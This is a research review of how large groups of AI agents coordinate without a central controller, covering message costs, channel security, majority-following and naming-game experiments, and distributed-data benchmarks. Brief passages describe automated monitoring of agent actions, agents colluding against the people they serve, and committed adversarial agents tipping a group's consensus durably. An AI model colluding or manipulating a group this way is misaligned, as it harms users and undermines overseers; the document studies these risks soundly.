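# Coordination among large numbers of AI agents without a central controller, and the security of their shared communication

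## Agents, copies and shared channels: the background

AI agents coordinate without a central controller when they divide up work or reach a common decision by exchanging information among themselves. A central controller is a single program, agent or person that assigns the work and whose decisions the others must follow. The subject draws on distributed computing, where researchers have studied for decades how separate machines reach agreement over unreliable networks. It also draws on computer security, because a group that relies on messages is exposed to every weakness of the channel that carries them.

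An agent here is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the loop as having four parts: a model that does the reasoning, a set of actions (each a call to a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code), a memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. At step *t*, the agent picks an action based on its history *h*ₜ, which at the start contains only the task. The environment returns an observation. The agent adds the action and the observation to the history to form *h*ₜ₊₁, then repeats the process.

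Messages from other agents reach a model the same way search results do, as text in one running record. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) built a system in which groups of agents send each other text. A notice that a message is waiting appears in the agent's history as the output of a tool, and the agent calls another tool to read the message. A teammate's claim can therefore change what the agent does next, just as a search result can, and much of the security problem follows from this.

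### What copies have in common

Two agents are copies if they run the same model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to text. Copies share the knowledge, skills, habits and blind spots stored in those weights. They do not share a context (the text an agent is currently processing) or a memory (notes it keeps for later). They also do not automatically share credentials, the passwords and keys that let an agent into other systems, so one copy may have access to a payroll database while another does not.

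Agents running the same model do not share a single mind. Jha and colleagues' agents never see each other's reasoning or tool results. An agent's only information about a teammate comes from messages that the teammate chose to send and the agent chose to read.

Agents with similar habits tend to repeat each other's work, as one of Jha and colleagues' tasks shows. Each agent explores its own copy of a tree of rooms, in which every junction has three doors leading deeper and one of the deepest rooms is the exit. At depth three there are 391 rooms, 27 of which are dead ends or exits, and a complete search can take 780 moves, usually more than an agent is allowed. All the agents see the doors listed in the same order, so copies with similar search habits walk down the same corridors, and the fourth agent adds much less than the first. When the researchers trained groups with a single team reward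 and let them exchange messages, communication cut repeated work by nearly 50%, and the groups beat equally many agents working alone by up to 9.4 percentage points. The models were small (1.7 billion parameters in this task), and they were trained in groups of four and tested in groups of up to sixteen. The result therefore supports the idea that communication reduces repeated work, but it is limited evidence about how a thousand copies of a leading model would perform.

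Blind spots can be worse than habits because adding more copies may not help. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or about 97% for ten agents with *p* = 0.3. But if a model averages 30% because it always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, any number of copies will still solve only 30%. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between, since they sample their output with some randomness and different contexts push copies in different directions. Still, a vote among copies is weaker evidence than a vote among the same number of independent judges, and a message that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling another.

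### Running, directed, self-coordinating

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. This figure is not evidence that 30,000 agents can cooperate, because they could all have been working on separate jobs without communicating.

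The company does supervise them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that every action passes through an automatic monitor before it takes effect, and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 go to humans. The monitor is not a central controller in the sense used here, because it can block an action but doesn't assign work or settle disagreements between agents. Anthropic does intend the monitoring to catch behaviour that builds up gradually across several agents.

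A large ratio of agents to staff also does not establish that the agents organise themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the hours of interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, so employees built tools to monitor their agents. These agents seem to be attached to people who are struggling to keep up with them.

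One way to relieve the people is to put an agent in charge. In such a directed group, the controlling agent, often called an orchestrator, splits the task, hands out the parts and merges the results. Kim and colleagues compared this design with three others over 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. In the first, agents work independently and a program combines their outputs at the end. In the second, decentralized agents talk to each other as peers. The third is a hybrid that mixes hierarchy with talk between peers. Mistakes made during the task multiplied 17.2-fold with independent agents and 4.4-fold with a central controller. The researchers attribute the difference to the controller checking results before combining them.

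That is an advantage, and groups without a controller need another way to catch errors. But a group with a controller depends on it. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a controller is a single point of failure, so whoever compromises it may bring down the group. The number of choices a controller faces also grows rapidly with the size of the group. To decide which of N agents should receive the next message, it chooses among 2ᴺ possible subsets, which is 1,024 for ten agents and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. In practice, a controller uses shortcuts instead of considering every subset, and these can lead to mistakes.

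Self-coordinating agents have no such authority over them. Jha and colleagues' groups are a fairly pure example, with no leader, roles or turn order. The researchers still designed the groups. They wrote a common prompt that explains the tools and the shared objective, and they rewarded the team as a whole during training. A leader may also emerge, with one agent collecting the results and telling the others what to do, but it is not a central controller as long as the others remain free to ignore it.

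Whether peers do better than a lone agent depends heavily on the task. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, decentralized coordination improved performance by 9.2% on web navigation, where agents can search in parallel. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The study's statistical model accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in performance, so these percentages are a poor guide to other tasks. The contrast between the two tasks is easier to trust, because agents can divide up a search but not a chain of dependent steps. Agents can also coordinate against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties, which is called collusion.

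### Three ways to pass information

A group's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) repeats a common list of four topologies: layered, centralized, decentralized, and a shared message pool. When analyzing cost and security, it helps to ask more simply how information gets from the agent that has it to the agent that needs it.

The obvious way for agents to share information is by direct message. Jha and colleagues give each agent a tool that sends text to one named teammate or to all of them, and the recipient can leave it unread. This requires the sender to know who needs the information, and in a large group it often doesn't. Li and colleagues avoid this problem with a publish-subscribe scheme. Each agent announces the kind of message it handles (for example, a "Python Expert" takes coding problems), and a matching component delivers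 each new message to the agents whose announcements fit it.

In a relay, agents talk only to their neighbours, and information moves through the group step by step. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) describes experiments with this restriction on groups of 4 to 100 agents, where the topology alone determines what each agent observes. News takes longer to reach agents farther from its source. If 1,000 agents form a ring and each passes news to its two neighbours, the agent opposite the source hears it after 500 rounds. Each agent along the way can also lose the message, shorten it by summarising, or change it.

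Finally, agents can leave traces in a shared store. An agent marks a task as taken, saves a half-finished program or writes a warning at the top of a file, and later agents act on what they find. Ants do something like this with scent trails, and biologists call it stigmergy. The writer and reader don't have to be active at the same time or know about each other. A store that every agent can read also removes the distance between agents in a network. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* excludes such a store because it would have made every topology equally dense.

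A shared channel is a place that several agents can write to and read from, such as a message board, a file store or a code repository. It can be hosted on one machine without making the group centrally controlled, because the channel does not direct the agents' actions. But the group still depends on that machine, and whoever runs it can delete or rewrite what is stored there.

### The cost of keeping everyone informed

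If every agent in a large group tells every other agent everything, each one has too much to read. A group of 1,000 has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose that in each round every agent posts 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, so this is a short paragraph) and reads what everyone else has posted. The agents write only 100,000 tokens between them, but each one reads 999 × 100 = 99,900 tokens, and the group as a whole reads 99.9 million. After ten rounds, each agent has read almost a million tokens of other agents' messages before doing any work of its own.

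| Agents | Pairs | Tokens each agent reads per round | Tokens the group reads per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 16 | 120 | 1,500 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 99,900 | 99.9 million |
| 30,000 | about 450 million | about 3 million | about 90 billion |

The load on each agent grows in proportion to the size of the group, and the total grows with its square. Jha and colleagues point out that if each of *N* agents broadcasts once, the channel delivers *N*(*N* − 1) messages, and that these take up context each agent needs for its own reasoning and task history.

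Spreading a single piece of news takes much less communication, but it is slow if agents pass it on one at a time. If each informed agent tells one other agent per round, the number who know can at most double each round. Starting from one agent, it is at most 512 after nine rounds and 1,024 after ten, so reaching a group of 1,000 takes at least ten rounds. Ten is the best case because it assumes that hardly any calls go to agents who have already heard. If agents pick whom to tell at random, many calls towards the end go to agents who already know, and each round misses roughly 37% of those still uninformed. Reaching them takes about seven more rounds, for a total of around seventeen.

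Reliability is a further constraint. Jha and colleagues consider a task in which one of *N* agents must gather a piece of information from each of the others, and every transfer (sending, reading and correctly noting down) succeeds with probability *q*. If the transfers are independent, the chance of collecting everything is *q* raised to the power *N* − 1. With *q* = 0.99 and 16 agents, that is 86%. With 1,000 agents it is about one in 23,000, and even if any of them may act as collector, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 4.4%. The calculation assumes no retries. Agents that notice a gap can ask again, and a large group would have to, which would require still more messages.

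So large groups have to limit how much each agent reads. They can summarise, filter, keep most conversations local, or leave information in a store where agents look up only what they need. All of these methods lose some information. Kim and colleagues describe a "coordination tax". A single agent has its whole history in view, whereas a group must compress what its members know into messages, which discards detail. Relying on messages also forces agents to act on reports they cannot check themselves, so it matters who wrote them.

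### Securing a shared channel

Security engineers usually divide the protection of a channel into several aims. Authentication means establishing who sent a message. A bank customer who gets a worrying call, hangs up and dials the number printed on the bank card is authenticating the caller. Integrity is the assurance that nobody has altered a message or file, much as the seal on a medicine bottle shows that nobody has tampered with the contents. Confidentiality is the assurance that only the intended readers can read a message, as with a sealed letter. Availability means that the channel works when its users need it. An emergency line loses availability if prank calls tie up every operator, even if nobody has forged or overheard anything.

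A channel can meet one aim and fail another. An impostor can send an encrypted note, which is confidential but not authentic, and a signed notice on a public board is authentic but anyone can read it. Even an agent whose identity is verified can lie, or tell different lies to different agents, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault.

A single agent can threaten availability without breaking into anything. In the group of 1,000 described above, an agent that posts 100,000 tokens in one round instead of 100 doubles the reading load of every other member.

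Authentication is especially hard among copies of one model. People recognise a colleague partly by voice or style, but copies write alike, and so does an outsider running the same model. Proof of identity therefore has to rest on something the copies do not share. The standard solution is a digital signature, a value that an agent makes with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A signature also protects integrity, because the check fails if anyone alters the signed message. Both protections depend on each agent keeping its private key to itself.

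"Stealing from agents" can mean three things, with quite different consequences. One is stealing messages, which lets the thief learn what is in them. The owner still has the originals and may never notice the theft. Nobody can make the thief forget, but the damage is limited to what the messages contain.

Stolen messages sometimes contain a password, which lets the thief act as the agent by posting in its name, opening its files and spending its budget. Systems that rely on the password to identify the agent can't distinguish it from the thief. The owner can cancel the password and issue a new one, provided somebody notices the theft in time.

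Agents commonly reach their model through a server, so reading an agent's messages or taking over its accounts doesn't normally give an attacker the model's weights. A thief who does get the weights can run as many copies as the available hardware allows, outside the owner's monitoring, and the owner has no way to disable the stolen weights. The thief can also search at leisure for inputs that mislead the model, and these will probably mislead the owner's copies too. The weights don't include any running agent's memory or keys, so they don't by themselves give the thief access to the group's channels.

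## Up to a thousand agents choosing between two equal options

Agreeing on one of two equal options is about the simplest task for a group without a controller. The agents have no information to gather and no work to divide, so the only difficulty is getting all of them to choose the same answer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured how large a group can become before it fails to agree.

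Each of the N agents starts with one of two options, half on each side. A program picks an agent at random and sends it a list of all the others, under random names, with each one's current choice. The prompt, which calls the others "friends", asks which option the agent wants to support and doesn't mention agreement or a reward. The answer becomes the agent's new choice, and the program picks again. Agents have no memory of earlier turns and don't see their own previous choice. A round is N updates, so each agent answers once per round on average. The program isn't a central controller, because it decides who answers next but not what they answer. It works more like a tamper-proof shared channel that every agent can read.

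Models tend to favour some words over others, and they choose "yes" over "no" so often that the researchers used the letters k and z instead. The researchers also swapped the two letters at random between updates so that any remaining bias would cancel out. They then ran groups of 50 agents for ten rounds, 20 times per model. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity every time, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in ten rounds.

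### The majority force

Let N₊ be the number of agents supporting the first option and N₋ the number supporting the second. The average opinion is

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N,

which is 0 for an even split and +1 or −1 for unanimity. The adoption probability P(m) is the chance that an agent picks the first option when it sees a group with average opinion m. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, De Marzo and colleagues could fit it closely with one formula:

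P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees. An agent picks either option with equal probability when β = 0, and always joins the majority, however slim, when β is very large. With β = 1.5 and a group split 55 to 45 (m = 0.1), it picks the leading option 57% of the time.

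This is enough to predict where a group will end up. If we score the first option as +1 and the second as −1, the average answer of an agent is P(m) − [1 − P(m)], which equals tanh(βm). The group stops drifting when new answers have the same average as the existing ones, that is, when

m* = tanh(βm*).

When β is below 1, the only solution is m* = 0, an even split, so any chance majority disappears. When β is above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two new solutions appear, one with a majority for each option. The same equation appears in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to align with the average of all the others and β is the inverse of the temperature.

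If β = 1.5 and m starts at 0.1, the right-hand side gives 0.149. Putting that back in gives 0.220, then 0.318, and the values keep climbing until they settle at about 0.86. In a group of 1,000, that is roughly 930 agents against 70. The membership of the minority keeps changing, because each agent has about a 7% chance of picking the minority option whenever it answers. The split stays the same because agents leave the majority as fast as others return to it.

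Unanimity therefore requires a stronger force. Suppose everyone already agrees. The next agent to answer breaks ranks with probability 1 − P(1), which is roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N will contain about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when

β > (ln N) / 2.

De Marzo and colleagues arrive at the same threshold by analysing how far the average opinion fluctuates around m*. With β = 1.5, only groups of up to about 20 agents can be expected to become unanimous. A group of 50 needs a β of about 1.96, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.45. Above the threshold, the time to reach full agreement grows with the logarithm of N, so even very large groups agree quickly. Below it, the time grows exponentially with N, and in practice a large group never fully agrees.

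### Critical group sizes

The threshold rises slowly as groups grow, so a model with a constant majority force could support quite large groups. But for most models β falls as the group gets larger. The critical group size is the point at which the falling β meets the rising threshold. The April 2025 version of the preprint gives these values:

| Model | Critical group size | β needed at that size | Main evidence |
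|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 | measured β; steep rise in time to agree |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 | measured β; steep rise in time to agree |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 | measured β; a single timed run at 1,000 agents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 | 3.5 at 1,000 agents | measured β, still well above the threshold |

The evidence is most limited for the largest groups. The researchers averaged the time to agree over five runs at most sizes, but for GPT-4 Turbo they had only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. This is probably because of cost, since ten rounds with 1,000 agents take 10,000 calls to the model, each with a list of 999 names. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is inferred from its majority force, not from a count of successful groups, though the inference is reasonable given how well the formula fits.

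It is unclear why β falls with group size. De Marzo and colleagues tested simple counting, in case models lose count in a long list, and found no major difference between models or list lengths. They therefore attribute the decline to the social framing of the prompt, but the counting test does not establish that cause.

A group that fails to coordinate can still come close to full agreement. Suppose β is 2.5 in a group of 1,000, well short of the 3.45 it needs. The equation then gives m* ≈ 0.986, so about 993 agents agree, which would be good enough for many purposes. The group loses its majority altogether only when β drops below 1, as happened with some of the weaker models when the researchers enlarged the groups.

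Small disagreements matter more if dissenters leave. In a separate simulation, De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 agents running Llama 3 70B, gave them ten rounds and split the group in two if both options still had supporters. They repeated this with each fragment until it had stayed together twice in a row. The group kept splitting until the fragments had around 25 agents, which fits the estimated limit of 30.

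The researchers also found that critical sizes grew exponentially with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They compared these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that a human can maintain about 200 personal relationships. University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* goes further and concludes that current models are significantly better than people at reaching a shared solution. The comparison doesn't support this, because maintaining relationships is a different task from agreeing on an option, and nobody tested human groups on the agents' task. A thousand strangers reading a running tally could presumably all choose the leading letter.

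*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, was published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The title now mentions majority-following, and the abstract describes the critical size as growing "rapidly" with capability, where the preprint had "exponentially". The results seem unchanged, since ScienceAlert reports ten models and the same four critical sizes from the published version. The newest model tested is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, and several date from 2023. If the link with capability holds, today's models could coordinate in far larger groups, but no critical size seems to have been published for any later model.

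### Options that the agents are not neutral about

Newer models do appear in a follow-up by much the same team. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, 100 pairs of opinions with real content, such as "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels". The formula now needs a second number, h, for the model's own preference:

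P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Because h is added to m, an agent with h = 0.2 responds to an even split as a neutral agent would respond to a 60 to 40 majority. When the preference opposes the majority, the outcome depends on which is stronger. It follows from the equation that, at β = 2, a majority for the disfavoured option can sustain itself as long as h is below about 0.27. An agent just under that limit picks its favoured option about three times in four when the group is evenly split, but a whole group of such agents can still get stuck on the other option.

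The researchers observed this in groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, which chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even start, the groups always settled on the first option. When 45 of the 50 agents started on the second, nearly all the groups settled there instead. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running the same model settled on renewable energy from every starting point. Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The researchers call this collective misalignment, which means only that a group settled on the opposite option from the one it would have reached from an even start, not that the outcome is necessarily harmful.

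### Conventions formed in pairs

Agents in a large group may not be able to see everyone's choice before making their own, because that takes so much reading. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let agents meet only in pairs, using the naming game. Two randomly selected agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't, and each then sees what the other picked. An agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger population.

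In groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from, four models all reached a convention shared by the whole group, three of them within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also succeeded, at a comparable speed. So agents can reach a common choice through local contacts alone, without seeing the state of the whole group, although here they were rewarded for matching their partner.

The letters were equally good, yet some won far more often than others. This was partly because individual agents preferred certain letters, but groups also leaned towards one option when individual agents had no measurable preference. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not reveal this group bias. Ashery and colleagues traced how it arose in Llama 3.1 70B with the letters Q and M. In their first encounter, agents picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. They almost always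 kept their letter after a match and almost always switched after a mismatch. By the third encounter, M's share had risen to 56.3%, because agents treated mixed histories unevenly. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, whereas an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) followed up by varying group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, and found that interaction can amplify an individual preference, create one where agents had none, or reverse one. In one reversal, single agents running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depends on the model. With "her" and "his",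 groups running Qwen QwQ-32B or Phi-4 converged on "her" and groups running GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 on "his", even though single agents of all four models behaved almost identically.

Chance matters less as groups grow. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically 100%. A couple of lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the slight bias in how the model responds to its memories determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

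The result for 10,000 agents comes from a simulation, not from live agents. An agent with two words and five remembered encounters can be in only 1,365 memory states, so Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing either word in every state and simulated large groups by drawing from these tables. Where they could compare the simulations with live models, the two agreed closely. The method depends on the agents having very little to remember, so it wouldn't work for agents with long and varied histories. Large Llama groups stayed mixed instead of converging on two of the word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

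Larger groups became less able to agree in the experiment that found critical group sizes and more predictable in the naming game, but Flint and colleagues point out that the settings are different in kind. An agent that sees the whole group reads a list that grows with N, and its majority force weakens as the list gets longer. An agent in the naming game reads about five encounters regardless of group size. The naming game also has a looser standard of success. Flint and colleagues counted a group as having converged when 98% of recent encounters were matches, so the group that split 993 to seven would pass.

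De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia cancelled out the agents' preferences by swapping the letters, while the naming game leaves them in. Since copies of one model share those preferences, they may agree on a real choice more easily than the critical sizes suggest. Their agreement is also less informative, because even in a large group it may just reflect a quirk of the model.

### Committed minorities

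A convention that arose by itself can also collapse if enough agents refuse to follow it. Ashery and colleagues started with groups in complete agreement on one of two names, then added committed agents that always used the other. The whole group switched once the committed agents passed a certain share, which ranged from 2% to 67% among the models, compared with around 25% in experiments with people. It takes more committed agents to overturn the name a model favours than to overturn the other one. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the name the model favoured less even without committed agents.

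The 2% threshold comes from a group of 48 agents running Llama 3 70B, so it amounts to a single agent. That is alarming, but it is hard to compare with the other results because those agents remembered only three encounters, while the other models ran in groups of 24 with a memory of five. For the other models, the researchers also counted only switches within 30 rounds, and a longer limit might have lowered some of the higher thresholds.

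Stubborn agents can also tip a group whose members see everyone's choice. In the 2026 follow-up, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 ordinary ones, then removed them. The 50 switched to that option and kept it after the stubborn agents were gone. No agent remembered the stubborn ones, but each continued to see the majority they had helped to create. With the energy options, even 225 stubborn agents failed to produce a lasting change. The abstract refers to "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but 35 of 85 is about 41%. The persistence is more worrying, because removing the stubborn agents, the natural response to an attack, wouldn't undo the damage.

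These agents were ordinary group members that voted the same way every time. They didn't forge or alter anything, so digital signatures on the messages would not have stopped them. Limiting how many members any one party can add would help.

### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In both naming-game studies, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on fixed networks where each could meet only three neighbours. They compared eight networks and memories of two, five and ten encounters, running each combination 18 times, for a total of 432 runs.

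Agents quickly learned to match their neighbours, but the whole group often didn't reach a shared convention. After about 200 encounters, half the runs were down to three letters or fewer, but only a minority had reached a single letter. Four of the networks consisted of tighter neighbourhoods joined by a few bridging agents. (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call these networks centralized, but they contain no controller.) Different neighbourhoods settled on different letters, and the bridging agents did worst because they kept receiving conflicting signals.

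A longer memory left more competing letters in both types of network, but it made clustered networks settle sooner and well-mixed ones later. When memory rose from two to ten, the settling time fell from 926 encounters to about 190 in clustered networks and rose from 419 to 615 in well-mixed ones. "Settled" only means that the number of surviving letters had stopped falling, so the clustered networks with long memories had mostly got stuck early. Neighbours matched each other 99.6% of the time in well-mixed networks with a memory of two, where agents soon forgot old disagreements.

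Such a group may have two or three incompatible conventions, with mismatches at every border between them, and can still look coordinated if more than 90% of encounters end in a match.

In their one small check on newer models, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini the histories behind 240 decisions from early in their runs (encounters 100 to 200 of 1,600), when agents still disagreed a good deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini 95% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 94% of the time. This suggests that different models respond to a short history in much the same way. It doesn't establish that groups of them would settle on the same convention, since the naming game can turn tiny differences in response into opposite conventions.

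### From agreement to joint work

A thousand agents can agree without a controller, but De Marzo warns against treating this result as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, he calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself." He also expects that goals or rewards would make agreement easier. That is plausible, but joint work has requirements beyond agreement that the experiment left out.

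Work often requires agents to do different things. Copies searching a tree of rooms already tend to repeat each other's work, and agents that joined the majority would make this worse. Dividing up a search requires something closer to the opposite of conformity, and a high β doesn't show whether a model has that tendency.

Most decisions also have better and worse answers. A vote can combine the agents' separate observations, but only if they report what they saw before they start copying each other. Dolan describes another preprint from the same team that adapts a classic conformity experiment from the 1950s, in which people had to match the length of a line after hearing others give a wrong answer. Models that were right 100% of the time when alone began to give the wrong answer when told that a group had chosen it, and did so more when the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than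 "kids" or "chatbots". The copying that lets a thousand agents settle on a letter can therefore also spread one agent's mistake through the group, so unanimity is weak evidence that the answer is right.

In the De Marzo experiment, every agent has complete, current and truthful information about the group and needs nothing else. In a project, agents usually know different things (a case that researchers have tested with up to 100 agents) and build on each other's results. In Anthropic's own trials with groups of agents that look for security flaws in software, the other agents can carry on if one misses a flaw. The company reports that coordination became much harder when agents depended on each other's work, as they do in large software projects.

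## Problems whose information is divided among up to 100 agents

If 100 agents each hold the sales records of one shop and need the total for the whole chain, no agent can work out the answer alone. Following the majority doesn't help either, although counting votes is enough when a group only has to agree on a letter. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on 30 tasks in which the information is divided in this way.

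For each task, the researchers split the data equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 copies of one model. Each agent's share stayed about the same size, so a group of 100 had fifty times as much data to process as a pair. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that none of them could solve the task alone, but assigned no roles. In each round, all the agents acted at once, and their messages arrived at the start of the next round. Depending on the run, they could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or write to a shared file store. Each run lasted at most 100 rounds, and the researchers ran each configuration once.

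### Finding the largest number

In one task, a program draws random whole numbers and divides them equally among the agents, who have to find the largest number overall. Each agent finds the largest number in its own share, which takes no communication, and sends it to one agent that acts as collector. The collector picks the largest of these numbers and its own and sends it to the others, and every agent submits it as the final answer.

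The agents worked out this division of labour themselves, although some of the prompts suggested looking for a coordinator. In a group of 20 running DeepSeek-V3.1, the agents sent nearly all their messages to agent 0, an obvious choice for copies of one model that all see the same numbering. This model scored 93% on the task, averaged over group sizes and channels.

The number of rounds depends on the topology. Liu and colleagues' agents could contact anyone, but suppose 100 agents hold one number each, must find the largest, and can talk only along fixed links. In a ring, the agents farthest apart are 50 links from each other, so it takes at least 50 rounds before every agent can know the answer. If each agent keeps sending both its neighbours the largest number it has seen, it reads two messages per round and 100 in total. In a star, 99 agents send their numbers to the one in the middle,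 which sends back the largest in the second round. If every agent is connected to every other, each reads the other 99 numbers in a single round and picks the largest itself.

| Topology | Rounds | Messages the busiest agent reads | Messages the group reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Star | 2 | 99 | 198 |
| Fully connected | 1 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Ten teams of ten | 4 | 18 | 198 |

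The last row is a compromise in which each team has a collector and one collector also gathers the ten team results. It takes two more rounds than the star, but no agent reads more than 18 messages. The star and the teams both depend on collectors reporting honestly. Full connection doesn't rely on collectors, but it requires every agent to read messages from every other agent, which overwhelms large groups when messages are longer than a single number.

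### Success by group size

Liu and colleagues sorted their tasks into three types. In aggregation tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. In chain tasks, such as computing a running total, each agent depends mainly on the agents next to it in the sequence. In shuffle tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent's answer may depend on everyone's data. The table gives success rates in per cent for three models with publicly available weights.

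| Model and tasks | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, aggregation | 85 | 72 | 69 | 66 | 38 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chain | 62 | 55 | 28 | 30 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, shuffle | 36 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, all tasks | 61 | 49 | 40 | 34 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, all tasks | 34 | 28 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, all tasks | 17 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

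These figures appear to be the average share of agents that submitted the right answer. The researchers call a run successful only if every agent is right, but some of their averages over the six group sizes reach 99%, which six all-or-nothing results couldn't produce. The share of groups in which every agent was right must have been even lower.

The channel mattered less than the model, and none of the three channels was best for every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with broadcasts (40%) and worst with the file store (32%), while GPT-OSS-120B did best with direct messages (20%) and slightly better with the file store than with broadcasts.

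Larger groups also had more data, so coordination may not be the only reason for the decline. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave all of a group's data to a single agent running GPT-OSS-120B. On aggregation tasks, it succeeded 97% of the time with the data of a two-agent group but only 20% of the time with the data of a 100-agent group. The success rate of groups running the same model fell from 82% to 10%. Much of the decline would therefore have happened even if the data had not been divided. Dividing the data lowered the success rate at every group size, especially on shuffle tasks, where groups of 50 and 100 never succeeded, while the single agent succeeded 27% and 10% of the time with the same amounts of data.

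The size of the gap is uncertain, however. Pairs running GPT-OSS-120B average about 62% over the three types of task in this comparison, but the figure for pairs running the same model is 34% in the main results. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Sharing information and combining it

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at exchanging information but bad at combining it. They write in their abstract that agents "often acquire sufficient information but cannot integrate it". Their breakdown of failures is more mixed.

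The breakdown covers about 300 runs, of which just over half succeeded, so it isn't a typical sample. The most common failure, in 112 runs, was that agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 submitted after hearing from only 28 of the others. In 90 runs, agents submitted different answers. In 86, an agent had received everything it needed and still got the answer wrong, in one case submitting 619 instead of 620. A run can fall into several of these groups.

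The agent had not gathered enough information, though this can also fairly be called a failure of reasoning, since the agent misjudged whether it knew enough. Stopping early can also harm the rest of the group, because an agent that has submitted receives no more messages and takes no further part. If it hasn't yet passed on its data, no other agent can get it.

Liu and colleagues' other main evidence is that many wrong answers were partly right. On shuffle tasks with 50 or more agents, for example, no agent got the full answer, but answers scored 8% to 16% for partial correctness. A partly right answer can result from combining complete data badly or incomplete data well, so these scores don't show which happened.

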